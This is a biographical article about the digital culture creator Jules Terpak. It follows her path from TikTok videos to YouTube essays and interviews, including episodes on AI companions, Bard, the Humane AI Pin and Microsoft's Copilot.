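# Jules Terpak: career as a technology and internet culture video creator

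## From a fitness page to TikTok commentary, up to 2022

Jules Terpak is an American video creator who explains how technology and social media change people's habits. She built her audience with short videos on TikTok, and since 2023 she has also made longer videos and interviews for YouTube. She calls her subject digital culture. Asked what had drawn her to it in an interview, *Logging on with Jules Terpak* (Garza, 2024), she said that it is about how humans and computers interact, and that it has far more to do with user habits, psychology and anthropology than the usual coverage of hardware or internet culture does.

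Terpak told Garza that her favourite of her own videos was about posting people online without their consent. She is interested in how filming strangers has become normal, how TikTok has made it more common, and how it takes some privacy and peace from the people filmed. She hoped to help make it less normal. Garza writes for Back Market, a retailer of refurbished electronics, and the interview includes a list of products Terpak recommends, so her comments there about shopping call for more caution than her account of her own subject.

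### Early videos and the fitness page

Terpak joined social media platforms roughly in the order they became popular. She posted on YouTube as a child, kept a blog on Tumblr in middle school, shared "far too much" on Twitter in high school, ran an Instagram account in college and then moved to TikTok.

*Jules Terpak is a new voice for Gen Z*, Kate Lindsay's interview for Embedded, gives more detail on the early years. Lindsay wrote Embedded, a newsletter about the internet, with Nick Catucci. Terpak made videos as a child for a year and a half or two years. One was a comic music video to Kesha's song "TiK ToK", but in most she sat and talked to the camera. She already wanted to interview people, at that point celebrities. She stopped making videos after other children at her middle school found them and made fun of them.

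Terpak returned to making videos through fitness. She had always played sports, and friends kept asking her for health advice, so in college she opened a second Instagram account only for workout videos. By her own account, it passed 100,000 followers in 13 months, though she did not say which 13 months. She enjoyed making videos again but found that she did not care enough about health and wellness to continue. She credited the page with finally giving her confidence in her skills.

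### From an internship to work culture

She studied to work in the healthcare supply chain, which gets drugs and equipment to hospitals and clinics, but at her first internship in the field she disliked how people there worked. "I realized how outdated so many of the practices were," she told Lindsay. From then on she was interested in work culture.

Around the same time, she watched a YouTube video with Andrew Yang, the entrepreneur who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020. Yang's signature proposal was a universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to every adult, regardless of earnings or employment. The guest biography for yWhales' *An Interview with Andrew Yang about Crypto and Politics* (2022) put national approval of the idea at 27% when he began his run in 2017 and 65% by March 2022, though a guest biography is not a neutral source for polling.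 A guaranteed income would change what people put up with at work, and Yang's argument for it relied heavily on machines replacing workers, so the proposal led Terpak from the subject of work to technology.

Terpak also drew on her own experience. She noticed that people only two years older than her had not grown up as invested in their online personas as she had. Hardly anyone was discussing this, and she remembered finding perhaps one YouTube video about Gen Z, the generation born from the late 1990s to the early 2010s. She thought her generation had grown up differently from earlier ones, neither better nor worse, and that somebody should talk about how.

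Terpak began making videos on YouTube and TikTok, and a marketing agency hired her because of them. She moved to New York for the job and kept making her own videos. By the time of the interview, she had cut her agency work to five to ten hours of consulting a week. She spent the rest of her time on TikTok and the opportunities it had led to, including one at Google, where she was becoming a researcher in training focused on young people.

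Terpak told Lindsay that a person's digital presence is now their portfolio, something like a résumé that shows the work itself instead of listing internships. She also thought that creators burn out quickly and would do better to use their videos to enter the field they want than to chase a large following for its own sake. Her own career supports the portfolio idea, since her videos led to both the agency job and the Google role. But it is only one case, and she already knew how to build an audience from the fitness page.

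### Two kinds of TikTok video

By early 2022, Terpak was making two kinds of TikTok videos. She researched and scripted what she called her green-screen videos, in which she spoke in front of a green sheet that editing software replaced with images and graphics. In the other kind, which she compared to a "public journal", she sat casually in a chair and gave her opinion.

The researched videos had a fixed look. The blog post *Should social media have opening and closing hours?*, by the agency M.T. Deco, describes Terpak speaking in a monotone at a desk, behind a microphone and against a background of graded colour, while animations pop in and out at the top left of the screen. The agency, whose founder and head of content had both worked in television news, saw this style as a nod to the evening news that stood out in a TikTok feed. Quick cuts and music that was probably popular on the app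 at the time kept the pace up. The post's title is the question Terpak asked at the end of one of her videos.

M.T. Deco also noted that Terpak listed her sources on Discord, a chat platform where creators often run groups for their followers, and that she had begun to make whole videos in reply to notable comments. The post is openly a fan letter, and the agency even invites her to call, so its praise counts for little, but its description of what appears on the screen is more useful.

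Terpak explained to Lindsay how much work a video could take by describing the one that had taken her the most, "work culture's rapid change", from a few months earlier. She had found about six competing explanations of why people were not going back to work, and had to read through all of them before she could condense them.

| Stage | "Work culture's rapid change" | Her usual green-screen video |
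|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 to 12 hours | 3 to 4 hours |
| Script | 3 to 4 hours | no figure |
| Recording | 30 to 40 minutes | no separate figure |
| Editing | no separate figure | 5 to 6 hours |
| Her own total | close to 25 hours | no figure |

With her usual editing time included, the stages of the long video add up to between 18 and a half and just under 23 hours, at least two hours less than her total. Most likely, the editing time she gave was her average, and this video took longer. If her total is right and she left out no other stage, the editing took between about eight and eleven and a half hours. She may instead have rounded the total up.

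An ordinary green-screen video was much quicker. If the script took as long as it did for the work-culture video, it would have taken roughly 12 to 15 hours in all, with more time spent on editing than on research. M.T. Deco had guessed that Terpak's videos must take "days if not weeks", maybe even months. Days is about right, since even her longest took about three full working days, which she had to fit around her consulting.

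Her equipment consisted of a podcast microphone, a ring light, a green screen that she priced at about $100, and a Canon G7 X, a compact camera popular with video bloggers. She had owned the camera for years and had dropped it, leaving its screen sideways. She estimated that the whole set cost maybe $500, which she acknowledged was a lot for a student but regarded as an investment. She had taught herself to edit. She disagreed with the common advice to start small because she thought a visitor to a new page should wonder why its maker did not have a bigger audience.

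She avoided following creators in her own field because she believed that people copy without noticing. M.T. Deco called her "pretty much the only one" covering her particular mix of media, technology, work and education. She estimated that she had received over 60 sponsorship inquiries and accepted four, all for things she said she used in everyday life. She did not name the four. Her consulting income presumably made it easier to turn down the others.

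### Her audience in early 2022

Lindsay counted over 269,000 followers on Terpak's TikTok account. The interview most likely dates from early 2022, because Terpak refers in it to "two years ago, right before the pandemic". She also complains that companies are now trying to push people into virtual reality, which fits the period after Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021. M.T. Deco's undated post gives a count of over 250,000, so it is probably a little older. Garza reported over 350,000 followers in May 2024.

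Lindsay singled out a video about Gen Z and misinformation, which had over 671,000 views on TikTok and another 34,000 on Twitter. In it, Terpak argued that every generation has a problem with misinformation, but that hers is so used to posting that it knows how to spread a false claim to a million people.

She considered this part of digital wellbeing, her main interest at the time. She admitted that the term was very broad, and used it for everything from a person's digital footprint to misinformation. Her interest came from a worry about her own upbringing. She said that half the time she had been more invested in being online than in her real-life relationships, and that nobody yet knew how this had affected her generation's development. She thought she could see an effect on people's attention spans, but this was an impression, and she cited no research for it. She was milder than many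 critics about the heads of the large technology companies. She understood the disdain for some of what they did, but pointed out that they were the first to face such problems on this scale and had no playbook to follow.

Lindsay thought Terpak stood out because she took her generation seriously, while many culture publications wrote as if it cared only about Y2K fashion and the make-up in the television series *Euphoria*. Terpak's subjects included how to prepare for virtual reality and how the pandemic had changed work. Lindsay joked that she was recommending someone who did her job better than she did. Lindsay was a journalist on the same beat, and her coverage was warm. Most of what it adds about Terpak's early career is Terpak's own account.

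### Yang's podcast and the aim of reporting

In the spring of 2022, Terpak appeared on the podcast of Yang, whose video had helped set her course. In the episode, *How Gen Z looks at college & careers, the future of work*, she and Zach Graumann, Yang's regular partner on the show, discuss changing views of education and work and the difficulty of becoming a content creator. They also discuss "the slap", evidently Will Smith hitting Chris Rock at the Academy Awards on March 27, 2022, so they must have recorded the episode soon afterwards.

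Yang does not seem to have taken part, as the episode's description names only Terpak and Graumann. Graumann had made episodes without Yang before. In September 2021, Graumann and Carly Reilly discussed the news in several episodes without him, according to Play Podcasts' *Andrew Yang Podcast*, a dated list of episodes. The show became Forward that October, and Graumann was on every Thursday episode from then until mid-December.

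Terpak was probably closer to a stand-in host than an interview guest, but no good evidence shows that she was a regular co-host. The description gives her no title, and her name does not appear in the entries from September to December 2021 or in Play Podcasts' entries from July to November 2022. She did at least one episode and may have done others in the first half of 2022.

Terpak wanted to do interviews next, though she told Lindsay that she did not mean "in a podcast style". She had hoped as a child to interview celebrities, but was now more interested in technology and business executives. She was tired of sitting alone in her room trying to keep up with the news, and wanted to meet the people building the things she talked about and to be critical of them. She did not want to work for legacy media, preferring to continue as an individual. She was not sure that "reporter" was the right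 word, but settled on "digital culture reporter".

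## Longer videos and interviews, from 2023

In June 2023, Terpak released "Hey I'm Jules", which introduced her YouTube channel and became the first entry in her podcast feed. She had posted on YouTube as a child and again after her internship, but this was a different sort of video.

According to her speaker page for CES, the consumer electronics show, Terpak first built an audience on TikTok and then moved her independent work to YouTube. "Moved" may slightly overstate the change, because in 2024 Garza pointed readers to Terpak's YouTube videos but still measured her audience by TikTok followers. Neither source describes Instagram as part of her later work.

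### Essays and a product trial

Some of the long videos were essays that Terpak made alone. In July 2023 she covered Threads, which Meta had launched that month as a rival to Twitter, and in January 2024 she covered TikTok edits, the fast montages of clips that fans set to music. In early 2024 she also tested the Apple Vision Pro, a headset that lays apps and video over the wearer's view of the room. Two years earlier she had complained that companies were pushing people into virtual reality.

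The second half of 2024 is easier to follow because PodcastAI's directory page *Jules Terpak* lists dates and running times for five consecutive episodes.

| Date | Subject | Guest | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 19, 2024 | The value of public likes on Twitter | none | 35 |
| July 31, 2024 | How Kamala Harris took over social media | none | 33 |
| September 5, 2024 | TikTok and music | Kristin Robinson | 73 |
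| September 16, 2024 | Influencers, algorithms and online crowds | Renée DiResta | 51 |
| December 17, 2024 | The evolution of the tech industry | Mark Cuban | 138 |

The first essay came out about five weeks after X, formerly Twitter, hid users' likes from the public. The second came out ten days after Joe Biden left the presidential race and endorsed Harris. Some directories date the Harris episode to July 2025, but that must be a mistake, since PodcastAI already listed it in February 2025.

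The five episodes total five and a half hours, and the three interviews make up about four fifths of that. In 2022, each of her scripted TikTok videos took her roughly 12 to 15 hours to make and ran for a few minutes at most. If a half-hour essay needed similar care, that would help explain why she made only two in those five months. An interview takes preparation too, but the guest does much of the talking.

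### Chomsky, Yang and other guests

Terpak's best-known guest was probably Noam Chomsky, the linguist and critic of the mass media. Garza and CES both mention the interview without dating it, and CES says only that it was about the current state of technology and media. It almost certainly took place before June 2023, when Chomsky had a stroke that left him struggling to speak. Terpak would therefore have been interviewing prominent people before she opened the podcast feed.

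CES describes her interview with Andrew Yang in the same general terms, but it is not clear which interview this was. Yang seems to have been absent when she appeared on his podcast in 2022. She may have interviewed him on another occasion, or the biography may be loosely describing that appearance.

Several of her other guests also studied or reported on life online, including Taylor Lorenz, who covers internet culture, and Jonathan Haidt, the social psychologist who blames smartphones and social media for a decline in teenagers' mental health. Robinson covers the music business for *Billboard*. DiResta, who researches online propaganda, had published *Invisible Rulers* that June. In it she explains how rumours spread through the interplay of influencers, algorithms and crowds, all three of which appear in the title of Terpak's episode. Terpak had covered a similar subject in her earlier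 video on Gen Z and misinformation.

### The Mark Cuban interview

Terpak had said in 2022 that she wanted business figures from the technology industry as guests, and Cuban was one. He made his fortune from internet companies and was at the time an investor on *Shark Tank*, the television show in which entrepreneurs pitch for money. The interview lasted two hours and 18 minutes, by far the longest of the five. Several entertainment sites wrote about it, so more of its content is on record than for her other interviews of the period.

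Sportskeeda's *Core competency* reports that Cuban talked about how creators can turn an audience into a business. He thought they first had to work out what they were good at, then find a capable manager and sell something besides videos. His examples included MrBeast, the YouTube creator who used his following to launch a snack brand and a burger chain, and the brothers Jake and Logan Paul. The Pauls emailed Cuban an idea when they were about 18, gave him a hard time when he did not like it, and later built their own product lines. Cuban called constantly producing content "a horrible business" because it depends on keeping people engaged every day while platforms and their algorithms keep changing.

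Terpak had also worried about burnout in 2022, but she saw videos as a way into another field, while Cuban wanted creators to own a product. His examples were among the most successful creators in the world, so his advice is hard to apply to someone with a few hundred thousand followers. Terpak's approach is more modest, and she had tried it with an audience of that size.

They also discussed TikTok, which a US law would ban unless its Chinese owner sold it by January 2025. Cuban said he had once tried to invest in Musical.ly, the lip-syncing app that later became part of TikTok. Soap Central's *It was insane* quotes him as saying he had loved being able to start a live broadcast and immediately have 15,000 people to talk to. He scrolled TikTok less than he used to and had liked it better when it was dances and music. "Now it's a business," he told Terpak. He had also invested in a company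 that makes virtual people, and he was unsure whether the technology would be good or bad. He thought it could leave users in a bubble, and could hurt influencers because anybody would be able to fake an influencer's life.

Cuban spent much of the conversation on his past. In the 1980s he ran MicroSolutions, which connected companies' personal computers into networks, and he went from office to office persuading people to give up their paper ledgers. He travelled to Boston for a course in the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 that cost $495, a lot of money for him then. He compared the period with companies' efforts to adopt AI, saying that in both cases people realised they had to do it. Sportskeeda's title *They were afraid* comes from his account of customers' reactions, though his example is not really one of fear. He described men who saw no need for a network because they could carry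 a floppy disk from one computer to the next.

Cuban also told her about Broadcast.com, which made him a billionaire when Yahoo bought it in 1999. Chris Jaeb founded it as AudioNet, and Cuban's partner Todd Wagner had suggested using the internet to stream Indiana University basketball games. Sportskeeda's *It's worth $5 billion or more or we're going to be out* says that Cuban had meant only to advise the company but was soon deeply involved in running it.

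Terpak had wanted to be critical of the people she interviewed, but these articles give little evidence of whether she was. They were written for *Shark Tank* viewers, and the ones on creators, TikTok and the 1980s quote only Cuban. Sportskeeda called her show both "Fishbowl Pod" and "The Jules Terpak Podcast", while PodcastAI lists it under just her name.

### The CES panel and the newspaper column

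CES listed Terpak for a half-hour, media-only session called "State of the Creator Economy". Her speaker page was already online in July 2025, so the session was most likely at the January 2025 show, about three weeks after the Cuban episode.

The page calls her a "digital culture analyst", whereas in 2022 she had settled on "digital culture reporter". She probably chose the new title herself, since speakers usually supply their own biographies. "Analyst" suits the essays better, although the interviews are closer to the reporting she had hoped to do.

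CES also mentions that she used to write an advice column about life online for *The Washington Post*, but does not say when. She had told Lindsay that she did not want to work for legacy media, and the column is at least a partial exception. The biography also describes her worldwide youth research with Google as past work.

### Back Market and her audience in 2024

Garza's interview with Terpak for Back Market, the refurbished electronics retailer, dates from May 24, 2024, although the page is now dated December 18. The earlier date fits the introduction, which lists Chomsky and Lorenz among Terpak's guests but not Cuban.

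Terpak said that her Nintendo Switch, her monitor and the Sony lens she used for all her videos came from Back Market, and that she always looked there first for new hardware. She also argued that companies release products more often than necessary, which leaves a huge stock of good used devices. She may well believe this, but Back Market uses the same argument to attract customers. Garza calls the company a fan of Terpak's work and does not say whether it has ever sponsored her videos. Even if it never paid her, the interview is marketing and therefore weak evidence of how people outside the company saw her.

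Terpak was now using a Sony lens, so she had changed cameras since 2022, when she used a Canon with a built-in lens. She found much of what she read and watched through social media, and checked the accounts she followed every month to avoid getting stuck in an echo chamber. She wanted her feeds to cause her "a degree of discomfort". Her main interest two years earlier had been digital wellbeing, but when Garza asked for her favourite way to log off, she said she did not feel equipped to answer, mainly because she felt she ought to be working.

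Terpak's TikTok following rose from over 269,000 in Lindsay's early 2022 count to over 350,000 in Garza's May 2024 count, a gain of about 30 percent, or roughly 3,000 followers a month. By her own account, her old fitness page on Instagram had grown more than twice as fast. But during the second of those years she was working on long videos for YouTube, and her TikTok following doesn't measure how many people watched them.

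## How AI became one of her subjects

Neither Lindsay nor M.T. Deco mentioned AI when they wrote about Terpak around early 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and chatbots were among the most discussed subjects in technology by June 2023, when Terpak started her podcast feed and released an episode about them. Over the next two years, she made five more episodes that mentioned AI in the title or short description. In 2024, Garza listed AI, misinformation and youth culture among the things people watched Terpak for.

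She had already come across AI in Yang's case for a basic income, which was largely about machines replacing workers and had helped turn her towards technology. But her first AI episode was about relationships.

### Four episodes in 2023

The June episode was about romantic chatbots and loneliness. Hadero (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, real emotion*, explained that developers design companion bots, such as Replika's, to form relationships with users, unlike the better-known chatbots that answer questions and help with homework. Hadero described a 39-year-old man from Michigan who tried Paradot, a companion app advertised as making users feel "cared, understood and loved", and began talking to it every day.

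Chatbot partners raise the question of whether a program can relieve loneliness or only makes it easier to go without other people. For Terpak, this was close to digital wellbeing, her main interest in 2022, and to her worry about having grown up so invested in life online. A chatbot partner takes that investment further because no other person is involved.

She was fairly early to the subject, though not the first. Replika had been in the news since February 2023, when its maker restricted erotic conversations and some users said they felt they had lost a partner. Hadero's article came out eight months after her episode. Psychiatric Times (2026) reported that by late 2025 roughly one in five American adults had used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partner, presumably including people who tried it once out of curiosity.

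In October 2023, Terpak interviewed Spotify co-founder Daniel Ek about audiobooks and AI. Ek was then the music-streaming service's chief executive and became executive chairman in January 2026, according to *Daniel Ek*, a profile on the interview database CEOInterviews.AI. Spotify had just begun to include audiobooks in its paid subscriptions, a change Ek also explained to the YouTube creator Ali Abdaal. Nadia's introduction to Abdaal's interview, in *Your Music Taste Could Signal The Books You NEED to Read*, promised hundreds of millions of people free access to almost every audiobook in the world. This overstated the offer, since only paying subscribers got the audiobooks, and their plan covered 15 hours of listening a month.

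Spotify was also adding AI voices to its service. Earlier in 2023 it had introduced a DJ with a synthetic voice that talked between songs, and in September it began testing a tool that translated podcasts into other languages while imitating the host's voice. Audiobooks are an obvious next use for such voices, though it is unclear how much listeners care whether a person is speaking.

Terpak's other AI episode that October was about viral AI-generated media, which had been plentiful that year. In March, many people mistook a generated picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket for a photograph, and in April a song imitating the voices of Drake and The Weeknd spread on TikTok before streaming services removed it. Terpak's earlier video on misinformation had been about how her generation spreads false claims, and the new tools made convincing fakes much easier to produce.

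She also had a reason to like such tools. When Garza asked what she loved about technology, she named "its ability to bring the visions in your head to life" much faster than before. She quoted George Lucas, the creator of *Star Wars*, on how artists push the technology of their medium to widen the range of their imagination, and said this was in many ways a wonderful time for curious and creative people. She did not mention AI, but her remark applies well to programs that make pictures from typed descriptions.

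In December 2023 her guest was Jack Krawczyk, who led product development for Bard, the Google chatbot later renamed Gemini. They talked about Bard and YouTube. Bard had been able to find YouTube videos since September, and ETCentric's *Google's Bard AI Is Getting Smarter About YouTube Content* (2023) describes a November update that let it answer questions about what was in a video without the user playing it. In Google's example, a person looking for videos on how to make olive oil cake could also ask how many eggs the recipe needed.

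This is convenient for the person baking the cake but less clearly good for the video's creator, because a viewer who already has the answer may not watch. By then Terpak was putting much of her work into long YouTube videos, so she had a stake in this. She had also worked with Google, which owns YouTube, on research into young people, though it is unclear whether that work had ended by December 2023.

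Krawczyk had already appeared on other shows. In May, two months after Google opened Bard to the public, he explained the chatbot in This Week in Startups' *Breaking down Bard with Google's Jack Krawczyk* (2023).

### Humane and the AI Pin

Terpak's only episode of 2024 with AI in its title or description came in April, when she interviewed Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno, the founders of the startup Humane. The two were married and had both worked at Apple. Humane's AI Pin was a small computer that people wore on their clothes and controlled mostly by voice. Instead of using an ordinary screen, it could project text onto the wearer's palm. When it launched in November 2023, it cost $699 plus $24 a month (Perrigo, 2023, *Humane's Ai Pin*), or almost $1,000 for the first year.

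Humane's founders thought people spent too much time looking at screens and that AI could help. In Inverse's *Humane's Co-Founders Want to Cure Your Screen Addiction With an AI Gadget*, Chaudhri said the Pin's operating system would do the work for its users, so they would not have to push buttons and scroll. The interviewer thought the founders were convinced that the future of mobile computing was AI that made technology less visible, rather than a headset.

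Earlier that year, Terpak had tested the Apple Vision Pro, a headset that puts a screen in front of the wearer's eyes. Humane tried to do without a screen, so within a few months she had covered two opposite ideas of what might come after the phone. Both related to her much older interest in time spent online. In one of her early TikTok videos, she had asked whether social media should have opening and closing hours, while Humane wanted to change the device without restricting when people used it.

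The Pin also had an outward-facing camera, worn on the chest, and a light that came on when it was recording. Terpak's favourite of her own videos was about people who post strangers online without their consent, so she had good reason to ask the founders about the camera, but there is no record of whether she did.

Nover wrote in *Let's 'pin' it on technical problems* that the device, which was meant to replace the smartphone, was getting "less-than-stellar reviews". Many reviewers found it slow and unreliable. Humane had been cutting costs since before Terpak's interview, and laid off ten people, 4 percent of its staff, in January 2024, according to the Wikipedia article *Ai Pin*. On May 22, Bloomberg reported that the company was looking for a buyer and hoped for between $750 million and $1 billion.

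In February 2025, HP agreed to buy most of Humane for $116 million, roughly 12 to 15 percent of what Humane had hoped for. HP got the operating system, more than 300 patents and patent applications, and most of the employees, but did not want the Pin. Humane stopped selling the Pin and, at the end of that month, shut down the servers it relied on, so existing Pins could no longer make calls or answer questions. Terpak had talked to the founders after customers started receiving the Pin but before the company was publicly for sale.

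### Mustafa Suleyman and Microsoft's companion

In April 2025, Terpak interviewed Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. He later co-founded Inflection AI and joined Microsoft in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Inflection's main product was Pi, a chatbot designed to be friendly and supportive.

Microsoft presented new features for Copilot, its AI assistant, at its 50th anniversary event on April 4, shortly before Terpak's episode. The company said it was aiming for "a true AI companion" that would be more useful because it was more personal. In AP News' *Microsoft's AI division head wants to create a lasting relationship between chatbots* (2025), Suleyman predicted that everybody would have their own companion, which would adapt to them and in time have its own name and style, and perhaps a face with expressions.

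The interview brought Terpak back towards AI companions, the subject of her first AI episode. In June 2023, people mostly associated the term with specialised apps such as Replika. Now Microsoft, one of the largest companies in the world, was using the word "companion" for Copilot, a product it hoped everybody would have. Microsoft was not selling a romantic partner, and Copilot's new features included help with shopping and other tasks. But a program that has a name and a face and remembers its user raises some of the same questions about attachment, even if the user only wanted help with a task.

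No source shows Terpak raising AI safety, regulation or catastrophic risk in her own work.

### Did AI take over her work?

The number of episodes does not support the conclusion that AI steadily took over Terpak's work, even with Google, Humane and Microsoft on the list. One podcast directory has 24 of her long episodes, and only the six described above have AI in the title or short description. The directory dates four of the 24 to 2025, but PodcastAI dates one of those, the Kamala Harris episode, to July 31, 2024. The count below uses the PodcastAI date for that episode.

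| Year | Episodes naming AI | All episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, from June | 4 | 9 |
| 2024 | 1 | 12 |
| 2025 | 1 | 3 |

If anything, AI was most common at the start, but there are too few episodes to establish a decline either. If the six AI episodes had been distributed randomly among the 24, at least four would have been in the first nine about 11 percent of the time. The three episodes from 2025 are even weaker evidence, since a single interview determines whether AI's share for that year is zero or a third.

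Titles are also a rough guide to what people talked about. The Ek episode counts as an AI episode, although it also covered audiobooks. The Mark Cuban interview does not, even though he discussed companies adopting AI.

The count also leaves out Terpak's short videos, which is a bigger problem because she built her audience with them. No TikTok video of hers about AI is known from before June 2023. She may well have made some then or later, since Garza named AI as one of her topics right after giving her TikTok following. If so, AI could have had a larger or earlier place in her work than the podcast feed suggests.

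The two episodes without a company guest, on romantic chatbots and viral AI media, grew out of Terpak's existing interest in loneliness and misinformation. The other four were interviews with people from technology companies, and each came within weeks of something the company wanted to talk about: Spotify's audiobooks, Bard's new YouTube feature, the first deliveries of the AI Pin and Microsoft's Copilot event. The timing of these four probably had more to do with the companies' launch schedules than with any plan of Terpak's to cover more AI.

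In 2022 Terpak told Lindsay that she hoped to interview the people building technology and to be critical of them. By late 2023 many of those people were explaining AI to the public, and some were willing to do so on a creator's show. But they had products to promote when she met them, and executives are least likely to say anything awkward about a product while they are promoting it.

No AI episode or short video by Terpak has turned up from the period after the Suleyman interview, between May 2025 and December 2026, nor has any article about such work. She may have moved on to other subjects, or she may have kept covering AI in short videos that nobody wrote about. The biography on her CES speaker page, which was online in July 2025, mentions technology and media but not AI, so it doesn't settle the question.
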